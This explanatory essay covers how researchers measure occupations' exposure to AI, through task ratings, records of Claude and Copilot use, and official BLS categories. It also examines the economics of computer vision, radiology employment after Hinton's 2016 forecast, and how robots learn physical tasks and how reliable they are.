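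Other researchers have measured exposure differently. Michael Webb compared the text of AI patents with O*NET's task descriptions. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock scored work activities for their suitability for machine learning. Earlier, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne labelled a sample of whole occupations as automatable or not, then used software to label the rest. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2022), Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues treated the Felten, Webb and Brynjolfsson measures as complementary, and noted that each depends on different assumptions about what AI can do.

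### What people already use the models for

All the measures so far estimate what AI could do. In March 2026 Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory of Anthropic published a measure called observed exposure, which also draws on records of what people do with AI. They build it in four steps.

1. They match Claude conversations, and the requests that other companies' software sends to Claude, to tasks in O*NET.
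2. They keep a task only if it appears at least 100 times in work-related use and if Eloundou and colleagues' ratings gave it a beta of 0.5 or 1.
3. They give the task full weight if Claude does it without much human involvement, and as little as half weight if people mostly work on it together with Claude.
4. They average the results over the occupation, weighting each task by the share of working time it takes.

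Suppose only two of the letting agent's ten tasks pass the second step. Firms have automated the advertisements, which count as 1, and agents write emails with Claude's help, which counts as 0.5. The other eight tasks count as 0. If all ten take equal time, her observed exposure is 1.5 ÷ 10, or 0.15, compared with a beta of 0.5.

Massenkoff and McCrory found a similar gap across the economy. In computer and mathematical occupations, language models could speed up 94 percent of the work according to the 2023 ratings, but observed exposure was 33 percent. For office and administrative work, the theoretical figure was 90 percent. Computer programmers had the highest observed exposure of any occupation, at 75 percent, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry keyers were at 67 percent. Thirty percent of workers were in occupations with no observed exposure, including cooks, motorcycle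 mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders and dishwashers.

The gap between 33 and 94 may include some work that AI could take over right away, but it also has other causes. If programmers used Claude for every task in their job but always worked alongside it, their score would still be only about 50 percent, because that kind of use gets half weight. Anthropic also cannot see people's use of ChatGPT, Copilot and specialised products. People don't use AI for some other tasks because of the law, missing software or the time it takes to check the result. For example, the 2023 raters scored authorising a drug refill and passing the prescription to a pharmacy as fully exposed, but Massenkoff and McCrory had never seen anyone use Claude for it.

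The measure also repeats the 2023 raters' mistakes. If they rated a task E0, it scores zero no matter how often people now use Claude for it. So far this leaves out little, because tasks with a beta of 0 made up only 3 percent of Claude use, but it will leave out more if models take on work that nobody expected of them in 2023. A small occupation can also fall below the minimum of 100 uses, about 0.0025 percent of the traffic, even if most of its members use Claude every day.

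Massenkoff and McCrory checked their scores against job growth projections from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. For every 10 percentage points of additional observed exposure, the bureau's growth forecast for 2024 to 2034 was 0.6 percentage points lower. The 2023 ratings alone showed no such link. Massenkoff and McCrory called the relationship slight but took it as some validation of their measure.

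Agreement with the Bureau of Labor Statistics' projections is weak validation of an exposure measure, because projections are forecasts and the agreement shows only that two groups of analysts expect similar things. The two groups are also not fully independent, since Bureau staff used Felten's scores, and later Eloundou's, to choose which occupations to study for the effects of generative AI. That overlap can't fully explain the agreement, because the Eloundou scores alone did not predict the projections. The Bureau also says it adjusts its projections for new technology conservatively, and only where there is convincing evidence of a change. Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in actual unemployment among the most exposed workers.

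Microsoft researchers built the other main measure of actual use. In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) identified which work activities people used Microsoft's Bing Copilot chatbot for in 200,000 anonymised conversations. Copilot and Claude have different users, so an occupation that scores high on both measures is less likely to do so only because of who one company's customers are.

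### The US government's categories

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (August 2026) combines five outside measures into an official classification. Three estimate theoretical exposure from AI's capabilities, and the other two are the Claude and Copilot measures. Because the five are in different units, the bureau uses percentile ranks, which show how an occupation compares with the others on each measure. It estimates missing values and sorts the occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. According to TechInformed, a technology news site, 206 detailed occupations are in the very high category.

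Ranks make the five measures comparable, but they don't show the level of exposure. If language models became able to do twice as many tasks in every occupation, no occupation would change its rank or category. A "very high" rating for web developers means that their exposure is very high compared with other jobs, but it doesn't show what share of their work a model can do. The bureau's announcement, *Employment Projections* (2026), describes the categories as showing how occupations compare with one another.

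The bureau also warns against reading the categories as forecasts of job losses, wages, productivity or the adoption of AI, and the categories do not separate automation from augmentation. For example, customer service representatives and web developers both have very high exposure, but the bureau expects employment of customer service representatives to fall by 5 percent by 2035 and employment of web developers to grow by nearly 4 percent.

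*Methodology for AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk*, from Digital Planet at Tufts University, combines several indices using principal component analysis, which sets the weight of each index according to the patterns the indices share. This avoids choosing weights by hand, but it gives more weight to indices that agree, and several indices can agree because they share the same error.

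### Which occupations rank high and low

The measures are in closest agreement about the bottom of the ranking.

| Measure | High exposure | Low exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Eloundou and colleagues, task ratings | Work that depends on programming or writing; information-processing industries | Jobs that need little preparation; farming, mining and manufacturing |
| Anthropic, observed exposure | Computer programmers, customer service representatives, data entry keyers, financial analysts | Cooks, motorcycle mechanics, lifeguards, bartenders, dishwashers |
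| Bureau of Labor Statistics, combined categories | Web developers, customer service representatives, personal financial advisors | Firefighters, dental hygienists, housekeeping cleaners |

The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, compared seven measures of exposure in February 2026. According to *Why hands-on jobs remain less exposed to AI* (Nordqvist, 2026), the measures strongly agreed that plumbers have minimal exposure, and construction and maintenance jobs in general scored relatively low. The measures disagreed much more about the occupations ranked near the top for exposure.

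Manual work is easier to rate than professional work. A rater needs no special knowledge to see that a chatbot cannot repair a leaking pipe. To rate a lawyer or an analyst, she has to decide how good the models are, what software someone might build, and whether a client would accept the result. Eloundou and colleagues found that their human raters and GPT-4 tended to disagree about tasks such as meetings and negotiations, where several people would have to change their habits before AI saved any time, and decisions and counselling, where a rule or custom calls for human oversight. People usually have these tasks in mind when they say that a job needs judgement.

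Measures of exposure can be too high or too low. General paediatricians scored 48 percent in the 2023 ratings, which may be too high for work that consists largely of examining children. Lawyers may score too low on the Claude records, because many use legal research services that those records don't cover. Anyone testing a forecast about junior lawyers should check whether the measure comes from ratings or from records of use.

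A job with low exposure to language models may still be open to automation, because most of the measures concern software that works on text and other digital information. Eloundou and colleagues found that their scores correlated negatively with measures of exposure to robots, so a job that ranks low on one list may rank high on the other. A language model could also handle a plumber's quotes, bookings and first guesses at a fault, though not the repair.

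Estimates of the share of workers exposed vary far more than rankings of occupations by exposure. In 2025 the International Labour Organization, the UN agency for work, estimated that a quarter of the world's workers were in occupations with some exposure to generative AI, and 3.3 percent were in its highest exposure category. A widely cited estimate for American workers was 80 percent. The populations differ, since many of the world's workers farm or sell goods in the street, and the definitions of "some exposure" differ too.

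### How far to trust the raters

Nobody has a set of correct answers for exposure ratings, so researchers check whether raters agree with each other. In *GPTs are GPTs*, human raters and GPT-4 agreed 81 percent of the time on whether a task was E1. That agreement is weaker than it looks, because each marked only about 15 percent of tasks as E1, and two raters who assigned that many E1 labels at random would agree about 75 percent of the time. The correlation between the two sets of E1 labels was only 0.22, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

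The raters agreed much more on whether a task was exposed at all, with or without extra software. They matched on 82 percent of tasks, compared with about 50 percent expected by chance, and the correlation was 0.65. The distinction between what a chat tool can do and what needs more software is therefore the least reliable part of the scheme. Alpha, which looks like the most cautious of the three scores, depends entirely on that distinction.

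The wording of the instructions also affected the labels. When the researchers gave GPT-4 two versions, its beta labels matched on only 76 percent of tasks. Scores for whole occupations are steadier because errors on single tasks partly cancel out, and people and GPT-4 agreed well on them. But GPT-4's average zeta was higher, at 0.55 compared with 0.46 from people.

Lyu and Thompson reported in October 2026 that AI raters get the order of exposure right but the level wrong, as had been suspected. If so, the claim that paralegals are more exposed than plumbers is reasonably safe, but the claim that a fifth of workers have half their tasks exposed is much less safe. Official rankings such as the Bureau of Labor Statistics' categories would be more reliable than the percentages in headlines.

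### How much credit for software that nobody has built

Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, found that the half weight on E2 was the biggest single reason their new index differed from the 2023 ratings.

The three researchers, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, updated the test for the AI systems of 2026 and had seven openly available models rate 18,796 occupation-task pairs. They told the models to imagine an AI agent that can browse the web and use office software with the worker's permission, but cannot access a company's internal systems. Each model rated the tasks both with and without extra context, which included recent news and research on the task and facts about the workplace, such as how much the worker is responsible for other people's safety. The context also included instructions to split the task into two to five parts and label it by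 the part that takes up most of the time, so that a nurse's home visit does not count as exposed just because a model can write up the notes afterwards.

Mouchel and colleagues kept the old formula but varied δ, the weight on unbuilt software, from 0 to 1. The version of their index adjusted to Claude use gave a lower count of exposed workers than the old ratings at δ = 0.5, the value in the 2023 paper, but a higher count at δ = 0.

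The letting agent shows how both can be true. Under the 2023-style labels, she has three E1 tasks and four that need more software, so her score is 0.3 + 0.4δ. Suppose newer raters decide that an agent with a browser can book viewings unaided, which makes four E1 tasks, and that only one other task would go twice as fast with better software. Her score is then 0.4 + 0.1δ. At δ = 0 the newer raters find her more exposed, at 0.4 against 0.3. At δ = 0.5 they find her less exposed, at 0.45 against 0.5. The two scores are equal at δ = 1/3, and no fact about AI or letting flats determines whether δ should be above or below that value.

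Mouchel and colleagues conclude that no data can settle how much weight an exposure score should give to software that doesn't exist yet. They are right that the weight isn't a fact about the technology, but the purpose of the score can narrow the choice. An economist explaining this year's hiring should set the weight low, while a college planning a course for students who will work until the 2060s should set it high, so a single published score can't suit both.

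They also tested adjusting the ratings to match actual use. Giving more weight to the AI models whose ratings best matched the Claude records shifted exposure towards legal, financial and analytical work and towards better-paid occupations. Giving the models news, workplace facts and instructions shifted it the same way, but proportionally less. Only 7.6 percent of tasks had any recorded use, and no recorded use can mean either that AI doesn't help with a task or that Claude's customers haven't tried it. The researchers therefore also published the unadjusted version.

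### What O*NET leaves out

Nearly every measure relies on O*NET, so any flaw in the database affects them all. The TaskNet project conducted 132 interviews to look for gaps and reported 79 tasks missing from O*NET in a November 2026 working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, an American network of economists. That is few beside the nearly 19,000 tasks O*NET lists, but the interviews covered at most 132 of its 923 occupations. Existing scores overstate exposure if the missing tasks are mostly informal, such as calming an angry customer or covering for a colleague, and understate it if they are mostly new computer work.

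Tasks that share a description can also differ in their exposure. In 2023, human raters mostly labelled O*NET's general work activities and then applied the labels to every task linked to them. The activity "execute sales or other financial transactions" covers both a casino cashier who cashes cheques at a counter and an online merchant who emails confirmations to customers. Any single label would be wrong for one of them. Eloundou and colleagues collected extra labels where the disagreements were large.

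The larger worry is that the method scores each task in a job as if the others did not exist. A plumber's customer pays for a working tap, which requires the diagnosis, the access, the repair and the safety check all to succeed. Speeding up the quote does little if the firm still has to send a trained person to the house. Task lists also often miss coordination, which belongs to no single task but is much of what a site foreman does when he decides which crew works where. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledged that their analysis would be largely invalid if a list of tasks is not a valid picture of how people do most of the work in an occupation.

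Most studies take their lists of job tasks from O*NET, an American database. According to the research brief *Workers' exposure to AI*, only a few countries, including the United States, Italy and Germany, keep extensive and regularly updated information on the tasks in each job. A study that applies O*NET to another country assumes, in effect, that a bookkeeper there spends the day on the same tasks as one in the United States.

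Researchers often use several exposure measures so that their findings don't depend on a single bad one. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation in Washington, ran its employment analysis on five measures and argued that the consistent results gave the findings added weight. If a result holds on all five, one rater's odd opinion can't explain it. But measures that draw on the same O*NET data share its gaps, so agreement among them is weaker evidence than agreement among independent measures. Equitable Growth's *Estimating AI exposure is useful for research* raises the more basic objection that nobody can know whether the scores are correct until there is evidence to compare the predictions with.

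## Which jobs are exposed to computer vision, and what happened to radiologists?

Language-model exposure scores leave out most of the work that people do by looking. A baker checks whether flour has spoiled, a truck driver inspects the vehicle before setting off, and a radiologist, a doctor who specialises in medical images, searches a scan for tumours. Computer vision could do or speed up part of each job. For most employers, though, a system built for one small task costs more than it saves. Radiology has had far more investment in vision tools than most fields, yet radiologists are still in short supply ten years after a famous forecast that AI would outdo them.

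### What a vision model does

Vision models can classify an image by picking a label for it from a fixed list, such as "spoiled" or "sound". They can also detect something by finding where it is, for example by drawing a box around a crack in a weld. To measure an object, a model marks every pixel that belongs to it, and software converts the count into a length or an area, such as the width of a tumour. Developers usually start with a model already trained on a large collection of general images, then fine-tune it by training it further on labelled examples of the task.

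Many visual checks break down into small classifications. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, counted about 20 yes-or-no questions in a truck driver's inspection, such as whether there is enough oil. A wildlife biologist who identifies an animal answers one question that may have 500 possible answers. Most tasks in the study had fewer than ten.

Inspection and image reading suit computer vision models because they largely meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions for a good algorithm, with many similar cases and an outcome that somebody can often check. Radiology also has the images, whereas bakeries don't usually photograph their flour. In CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*, a radiologist says that nearly every X-ray, CT scan and MRI scan in the United States is available in digital form.

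### When a vision system is cheaper than a worker

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond AI Exposure*, estimated which visual tasks American firms would save money by automating. They picked out 190 of O*NET's 2,087 work activities that computer vision might replace in some way, such as "Inspect items for damage or defects". They then reviewed by hand the 1,922 pairs of a task and one of these activities, and identified 420 vision tasks. The team used pairs because O*NET often puts different kinds of work in one task. For example, interpreting an ultrasound image counted as a vision task, but operating the ultrasound machine did not.

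About 36 percent of jobs in US non-farm businesses had at least one vision task. These tasks made up between 2 and 30 percent of any occupation and accounted for only 1.6 percent of all pay. MIT News, citing Bloomberg, reported that Neil Thompson, who led the research, expected more automation in retail and healthcare than in construction, mining or real estate.

To estimate the cost of a system, the researchers needed to know how accurate it had to be. They asked people who knew each job, about nine per task on average, how often workers make mistakes. Accuracy is expensive. In the formula that Svanberg and colleagues used, halving the error rate takes roughly 320 times as many labelled examples. To the cost of data and computing they added $1,765,000 to build the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it. They assumed that it would last five years and reduced later costs and savings by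 5 percent a year, because money is worth less the later it arrives. A firm should automate if the total is less than it would pay people for the same work over the same period:

cost of system < workers × pay and benefits × share of time on the task × 4.55

The 4.55 is what five yearly payments of one dollar are worth after the 5 percent reductions.

The paper's example is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6 percent of the job checking ingredients. The bakery could save at most 5 × $48,000 × 0.06, or about $14,000 a year, in wages. Maintenance alone would cost about 17 times as much. The paper's figures also show how large a bakery would have to be before the system paid for itself, counting benefits as well as wages. The "bare-bones" case assumes that data and computing are free and that a small team of engineers is enough.

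| | Full system | Bare-bones system |
|---|---|---|
| Cost to build | $1,765,000 | $165,000 |
| Maintenance per year | $242,840 | $122,840 |
| Five-year cost, before any data or computing | about $2.9 million | about $720,000 |
| Bakers needed to break even | about 150 | about 38 |

Svanberg and colleagues found that, at January 2024 costs, firms across the economy would save money by automating vision tasks that account for only 23 percent of the pay for all such tasks, or 0.4 percent of all pay. Changing one cost at a time raised the 23 percent to 33 percent at most, and the bare-bones case raised it to 49 percent.

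The estimate has several weaknesses. The engineering costs come from a single case study of a project that predicted time series and didn't involve images, and the researchers applied them equally to all 420 tasks. About 40 percent of the tasks need more than 95 percent accuracy, which is outside the range of the data used for the cost formula. The calculation also leaves out cheaper systems that help workers but can't do a task as well as they can. In the bare-bones result, tasks accounting for about half of the pay would still cost too much to automate even with most of the cost removed, so the uncertainty about engineering costs is less of a concern.

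The number of users matters much more. If one system did a given task for the whole economy, automating tasks that account for 88 percent of vision-task pay would have been worthwhile even in 2024. A software company can approach that scale by selling one product to many firms, but it has to persuade each customer, and many won't share their images. A system that finds broken bones on X-rays may also be useless for finding cancer on ultrasound.

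Li and colleagues, a team that includes four of the same researchers, updated the analysis in March 2026 and allowed firms to automate part of a task. They found that a firm acting alone would find it worthwhile to automate work that accounts for 10.8 percent of vision-task pay. Only 2.4 percentage points of that came from tasks that a system would do entirely. The rest came from systems that would do most of a task and leave the hardest cases to a person, because the last few percentage points of accuracy cost so much. If the firms in an industry group shared a system, the total rose to 96.7 percent.

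Among other changes, the newer calculation counts only the part of each task that depends on sight. This shrinks the possible savings, so the drop from 23 to 10.8 percent doesn't mean that the technology has got worse. The newer calculation also reuses the 2024 figures for engineers, data and computing.

Neither estimate includes the cost of using general models that can read images without fine-tuning. In 2024 Svanberg and colleagues doubted that such models would replace specialised ones, partly because some tasks depend on data that outside developers have not seen, such as customers' photographs of a manufacturer's own parts. They also expected progress in general models to slow as training costs rose. The first reason still has some force, though a manufacturer can now show a general model its parts catalogue along with the photograph. Their prediction of slower progress now looks wrong.

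For the bakery, a general model on a phone removes nearly all of the $2.9 million. But the five bakers together spend only 0.3 of one person's time on checks, a few seconds here and there. Photographing the flour may take as long as looking at it, and the bakery can't employ 0.3 fewer bakers. Cheap general models are therefore more likely to cut jobs where somebody looks at images for hours at a time.

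### Hinton's forecast and the decade after it

Radiologists look at images for hours at a time, and in 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a machine-learning conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was completely obvious that deep learning, the technique behind modern vision models, would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* recounts that he compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down.

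The tools arrived quickly. According to Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, researchers released CheXNet in 2017, a model trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays that detected pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must authorise medical devices before companies can sell them, authorised 18 AI devices in 2016 and 335 in 2025. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 devices on the FDA's list by September 2026, of which 1,230 were in radiology. The American College of Radiology lists fewer, with more than 500 cleared imaging products. The FDA's list is longer, probably because it counts new versions separately and includes scanners with AI built in.

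Authorisation is weak evidence that a tool helps patients. Of the 1,614 devices, 1,553 took a route called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, usually without a new clinical trial. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of the devices authorised by early December 2025 to registered trials that followed patients forward in time. Three had been studied for outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

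Breast screening has some of the best trial evidence. Sweden's MASAI trial randomly assigned about 80,000 women either to the usual reading of their mammograms by two radiologists or to a process in which AI scored each mammogram first. One radiologist then read most of the AI-scored images, and two read those with the highest risk. The first results, in 2023, showed 44 percent fewer readings by radiologists with no loss of accuracy. The AI-supported process found slightly more cancers, 6.1 per 1,000 women against 5.1. But the task involves only one question and one type of image, and the usual Swedish process takes more labour than the one in many American clinics, where only one radiologist reads each mammogram.

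Contrary to Hinton's forecast, the number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10 percent in ten years, according to the economist Christoph Herpfer, whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed in July 2026 for *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*. Jensen Huang has cited twice that growth, though he may have been using a different count. The recruitment site RadBoard.io found 7,469 open radiology posts in May 2026, a fifth of which had been open for more than 60 days. Radiologists' average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9 percent in a year.

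Average pay was $520,000 in another survey, 48 percent more than in 2015, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, which summarizes Mousa's article. US consumer prices rose by about a third over that decade, so if the 48 percent isn't adjusted for inflation, the real increase is closer to 10 percent. Vacancies and pay are better guides to demand than the number of radiologists, because training takes years and hospitals offer a limited number of training places.

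In 2025 Hinton told the New York Times that he had been talking only about image analysis. He was partly right about that, since software now matches or beats radiologists at some image-reading tasks. But his advice to stop training radiologists was a forecast about jobs, and it was wrong. A doctor who started training in 2016 would have qualified in the early 2020s, when there was a shortage.

### Why radiologists kept their jobs

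Most radiologists do much more than read images. Reading takes up 36 percent of their time, according to Mousa's figures as reported by Slashdot. They also advise other doctors, talk to patients and teach, and some carry out procedures with needles and catheters. Huang and Herpfer both give this range of work as a reason the occupation survived, but it doesn't explain why hospitals want more radiologists. If software had taken over all of the reading and nothing else had changed, hospitals would have needed about a third fewer.

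Demand has to explain the rest. Americans are older than they were in 2016, and more of them have health insurance. *Addressing Radiology's Workforce Crisis* (Siddiqui, 2026) describes rapidly growing numbers of scans alongside the shortage, and some hospitals and imaging centres have had backlogs of more than a month. Huang's argument depends on this kind of backlog. Rising demand also makes it hard to tell how AI has affected the need for radiologists, because nobody knows how many hospitals would be seeking without AI, and the shortage could have been worse.

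The rules also protect radiologists. Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading, so a hospital that let software work alone would lose the fee. It is unclear who would be responsible if the software missed a cancer. These rules protect the radiologist's role in approving scans more than the hours of work, because a physician who checks a draft can read more scans than one who starts from scratch.

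The tools have also mostly been much narrower than the job. CheXNet's well-known result was for pneumonia, but a radiologist who reads a chest X-ray for pneumonia must also notice a broken rib or an unexpected tumour. Mousa reported that models' accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at hospitals that did not supply their training data. Only about half of US radiologists use AI, largely to decide which scans to read first, sharpen images and summarise reports.

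The bakery's cost problem is much smaller in radiology, because vendors already sell the same product to many hospitals. The low use of AI there is therefore more likely due to how little of the work each product covers, and to the rules on payment and responsibility.

### What newer models could change

Of these explanations, the narrowness of the tools is the most likely to disappear. In September 2026 the FDA cleared a product from a2z Radiology AI that flags 10 findings on scans of the abdomen and pelvis, up from seven for the company's earlier product (Imaging Technology News' *a2z Radiology AI Expands Abdomen-Pelvis CT Triage Portfolio* (2026)). That month it also cleared a chest X-ray tool from DeepHealth built on a foundation model (one pretrained on broad data and then adapted), according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Some systems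 can also write a preliminary report, so they take over some of the work beyond reading the image.

General models could do more than narrow tools, because a single model could look for anything a radiologist might mention and explain its reading in words. None had reached the FDA's list by September 2026. Mesko found no authorised device that used generative AI or a large language model. The first decade after Hinton's forecast mostly tested narrow tools, so this famous case is weaker evidence about the next ten years than people might assume.

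Regulation will slow the change. An FDA order that took effect on September 17, 2026 keeps four kinds of radiology software under review before sale, including software that helps detect cancer. The Australian company Harrison.ai had asked for a partial exemption for makers that already had a related device cleared, and offered to monitor its products after release. The FDA refused (康, 2026, *美FDA最終令生效 放射科AI軟體上市前仍須嚴格審批*). A company that improves its model every few weeks therefore can't release each clinically important change to hospitals without review.

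Some hospital executives think the rules are already the main obstacle to replacing radiologists with AI. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* reports his claim and argues that AI isn't ready to do so at any meaningful scale. Rad AI's *Radiologists Aren't Being Replaced by AI* quotes a more limited claim by David Lubarsky, who heads another New York hospital network. He said that in low-risk patients whose scan is essentially normal, AI reads it correctly 99.97 percent of the time. Taken literally, this figure covers only scans already known to be normal, so it shows that the software rarely raises a false alarm. It doesn't show how often the software would miss a cancer, which a hospital would need to know before letting normal results go out unread.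 Both sides have a financial interest, since Rad AI sells software to radiologists and hospital chiefs want lower costs.

If insurers started to pay for AI readings of normal scans, the effect would depend on how many scans are normal and how fast the total number of scans keeps growing. Screening would probably change first, because most people screened are healthy.

Training is a further worry. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, argues that people can safely hand a task to a machine only if they understand the task well enough to notice the machine's mistakes, and trainees have traditionally learned this by reading many routine scans. Jones (2026), in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists*, fears that AI may be "eliminating the way in" to the work. His evidence concerns radiologic technologists, who operate the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area has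 about 2,920 of them, roughly 600 fewer than a labour market of its size would normally have, and software that reads images doesn't fill those posts. American programmes that train diagnostic radiologists offered 1,208 places in 2025, 4 percent more than the year before.

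## How do robots learn physical tasks, and how reliable are they?

Automating a physical task, such as lifting a patient onto a scanner's table, requires a robot. A robot that can cope with situations nobody programmed in advance is a learning system, like the software that reads the scan. Some of these robots handle goods with more than 99 percent reliability in warehouses laid out to suit them. But in September 2026, one of the leading humanoid robots finished a whole chore in 56 percent of its attempts in unfamiliar homes.

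### Programmed arms and learning robots

Most industrial robots repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey by Rivière and Denain (2026) for the research group Epoch AI, gives the example of an arm that welds the same joint on a car frame thousands of times. The arm needs hardly any perception, because the factory brings every frame to the same spot. If a frame arrived ten centimetres out of place, the arm would miss the joint.

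A learning robot's software continually turns the latest camera images into the next movement, so the robot can reach for a towel wherever it lies. Engineers couldn't have programmed this step by step, because a crumpled towel can take countless shapes.

Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks people find hard, such as chess, are often easy to automate, while tasks a child can do, such as picking up a chess piece, are very hard to automate. The usual explanation is that evolution adapted people so well to handling objects that they do it without thinking, which makes Moravec's paradox another case of Polanyi's paradox.

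In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence, a San Francisco company that makes AI for robots, attributed the paradox to a shortage of data. The web is full of mathematics and argument, but people rarely post instructions for how to move an arm to scrub a greasy pan. If the company is right, robots should improve quickly once someone collects enough records of physical work, but more data will help less if the difficulty lies mainly in robots' hands and sense of touch.

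### Learning from demonstrations

Most learning robots acquire a task by imitation. The roboticist Benjie Holson, in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games* (September 2025), described the usual procedure. A person steers the robot through an activity that lasts 10 to 30 seconds, either by moving a second pair of arms that the robot copies or by wearing a headset and holding controllers. The person repeats the activity hundreds of times, while the robot records its camera images and the movement the person chose at each moment. Engineers then train a neural network to predict the movement from the images. In the simplest version, training makes this total as small as possible:

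total error = sum over all recorded moments of (movement the network predicts − movement the person made)²

The trained network is called a policy, a rule that turns camera images into movements. It is reliable only in situations that resemble the recorded demonstrations. If the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the next images look slightly unlike any demonstration, so the next movement is a little worse, and the errors can grow until the robot is in a position that no demonstration covered. Developers counter this by also recording recoveries from mistakes, and by letting the robot practise and reinforcing what works.

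Robots are also less likely to complete longer tasks, because each step is another chance to fail. If a robot completes each step with probability p, and the steps are independent, it completes all n steps with probability pⁿ. A robot that succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time would therefore complete a 20-step task about 82 percent of the time (0.99²⁰).

| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
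|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

A robot that cannot recover from failures can fail at only about one step in 2,000 if it is to finish a 20-step task 99 percent of the time. If it succeeds at each step 99 percent of the time, it will finish the task only 82 percent of the time. That rises to 99.8 percent if the robot detects each failure and gets one more try at the step with the same odds. Retrying helps only when the failure can be undone, as when the robot drops a towel rather than an egg.

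### Robot foundation models

Collecting hundreds of demonstrations for every task in every place would be far too expensive for most work. Developers can instead adapt one broadly pretrained model, called a robot foundation model, to each task with fewer demonstrations. The most common type is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the plate on the stove" and outputs movements. For a single arm, each output is typically seven numbers: three to move the hand, three to turn it and one to open or close the gripper.

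Many of these models are built on a model already trained on text and pictures. In an interview for Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, Holson gave the example of filling a teapot. The model already has information about teapots and water, so the demonstrations only need to teach it the movements.

Pretraining on robot data matters even more. Physical Intelligence adapted two models to the same household tasks, one with broad robot pretraining and one without. The model without it completed none of the tasks and got 9 percent of the way through them on average, while the model with it got 72 percent of the way. The Toyota Research Institute ran a larger comparison, with 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. According to Rivière and Denain, on nearly every task the institute's pretrained model matched or beat models trained for a single task.

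Robot recordings are scarce, so developers now also train models on videos of people. *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that a model gained more from human videos the more varied its earlier robot training had been. Nvidia's *EgoScale* (2026) used more than 20,000 hours of first-person video and found that prediction error fell steadily as the amount of video multiplied.

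The robot maker Figure pays for data on a much larger scale. Figure said in *Introducing Index* that outside suppliers could not provide enough variety, so it built an app through which people upload videos of their own activities. Fox (2026) reports in *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* that by October 2026 more than 90,000 people were contributing each week and the collection was growing by about 35 minutes of video every second. At that rate, Figure collects as much video in about ten hours as EgoScale used in total.

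### What robots could do in early 2026

Rivière and Denain reviewed the evidence on 14 tasks in February 2026 and put each into one of five classes of readiness. For each task, they assessed the robot that did it best, whatever its shape, and excluded robots that were scripted or steered by a person.

| Readiness | What it means | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture; cooking simple meals |
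| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown single skills, under severe constraints | Connecting cables inside a PC; inserting small objects such as keys; watering plants; cleaning a kitchen; taking out the rubbish |
| Validated in lab | Robots do most of the task with reasonable reliability in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor belt; folding basic laundry; tidying a bedroom |
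| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in the real world, in limited places | Taking a person through a large building; delivering food |
| Production deployment | Firms use the robots commercially and gain from them | Picking and placing varied warehouse items; underwater inspection |

Only one of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, warehouse picking, had reached production. Amazon's Vulcan arm, for example, takes items as different as books and bags of sweets from storage and calls for a person when it can't pick something up. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that reliability in such warehouses is over 99 percent and possibly 99.9. Navigation was further ahead because it tolerates larger errors. A robot can be ten centimetres off course when crossing a room but not when reaching for a glass.

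The main bottleneck was transfer, a robot's ability to handle objects, places or tasks it was not trained on. Most demonstrations showed a robot in the setting where it had learned the task. Amazon's Vulcan robot needs less transfer than a household robot because Amazon designs the storage, keeps people out of the arm's area and changes the setup little from day to day. Builders and surgeons can't standardize their working conditions in the same way, because construction sites change constantly and patients differ.

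Robots were typically 3 to 10 times slower than people. Rivière and Denain thought this was a smaller problem because a robot can work 20 hours a day. That is true at the faster end of the range, where 20 hours of robot work equals 6.7 hours of a person's, or most of a shift. At the slower end, it equals two hours. Speed matters less at home, where the owner can go out while the robot folds the washing.

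### Holson's household challenge

Holson thought laundry-folding robots were making people too optimistic about the field. Folding a towel takes little force, no delicate finger movements, and precision of only a few centimetres. In September 2025 he set 15 harder tasks in five categories, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each, and filmed himself doing them. A robot had to complete each task without human control, in one uncut video, and could take up to ten times as long as he did. He expected it to be a year or more before robots could do the hardest tasks.

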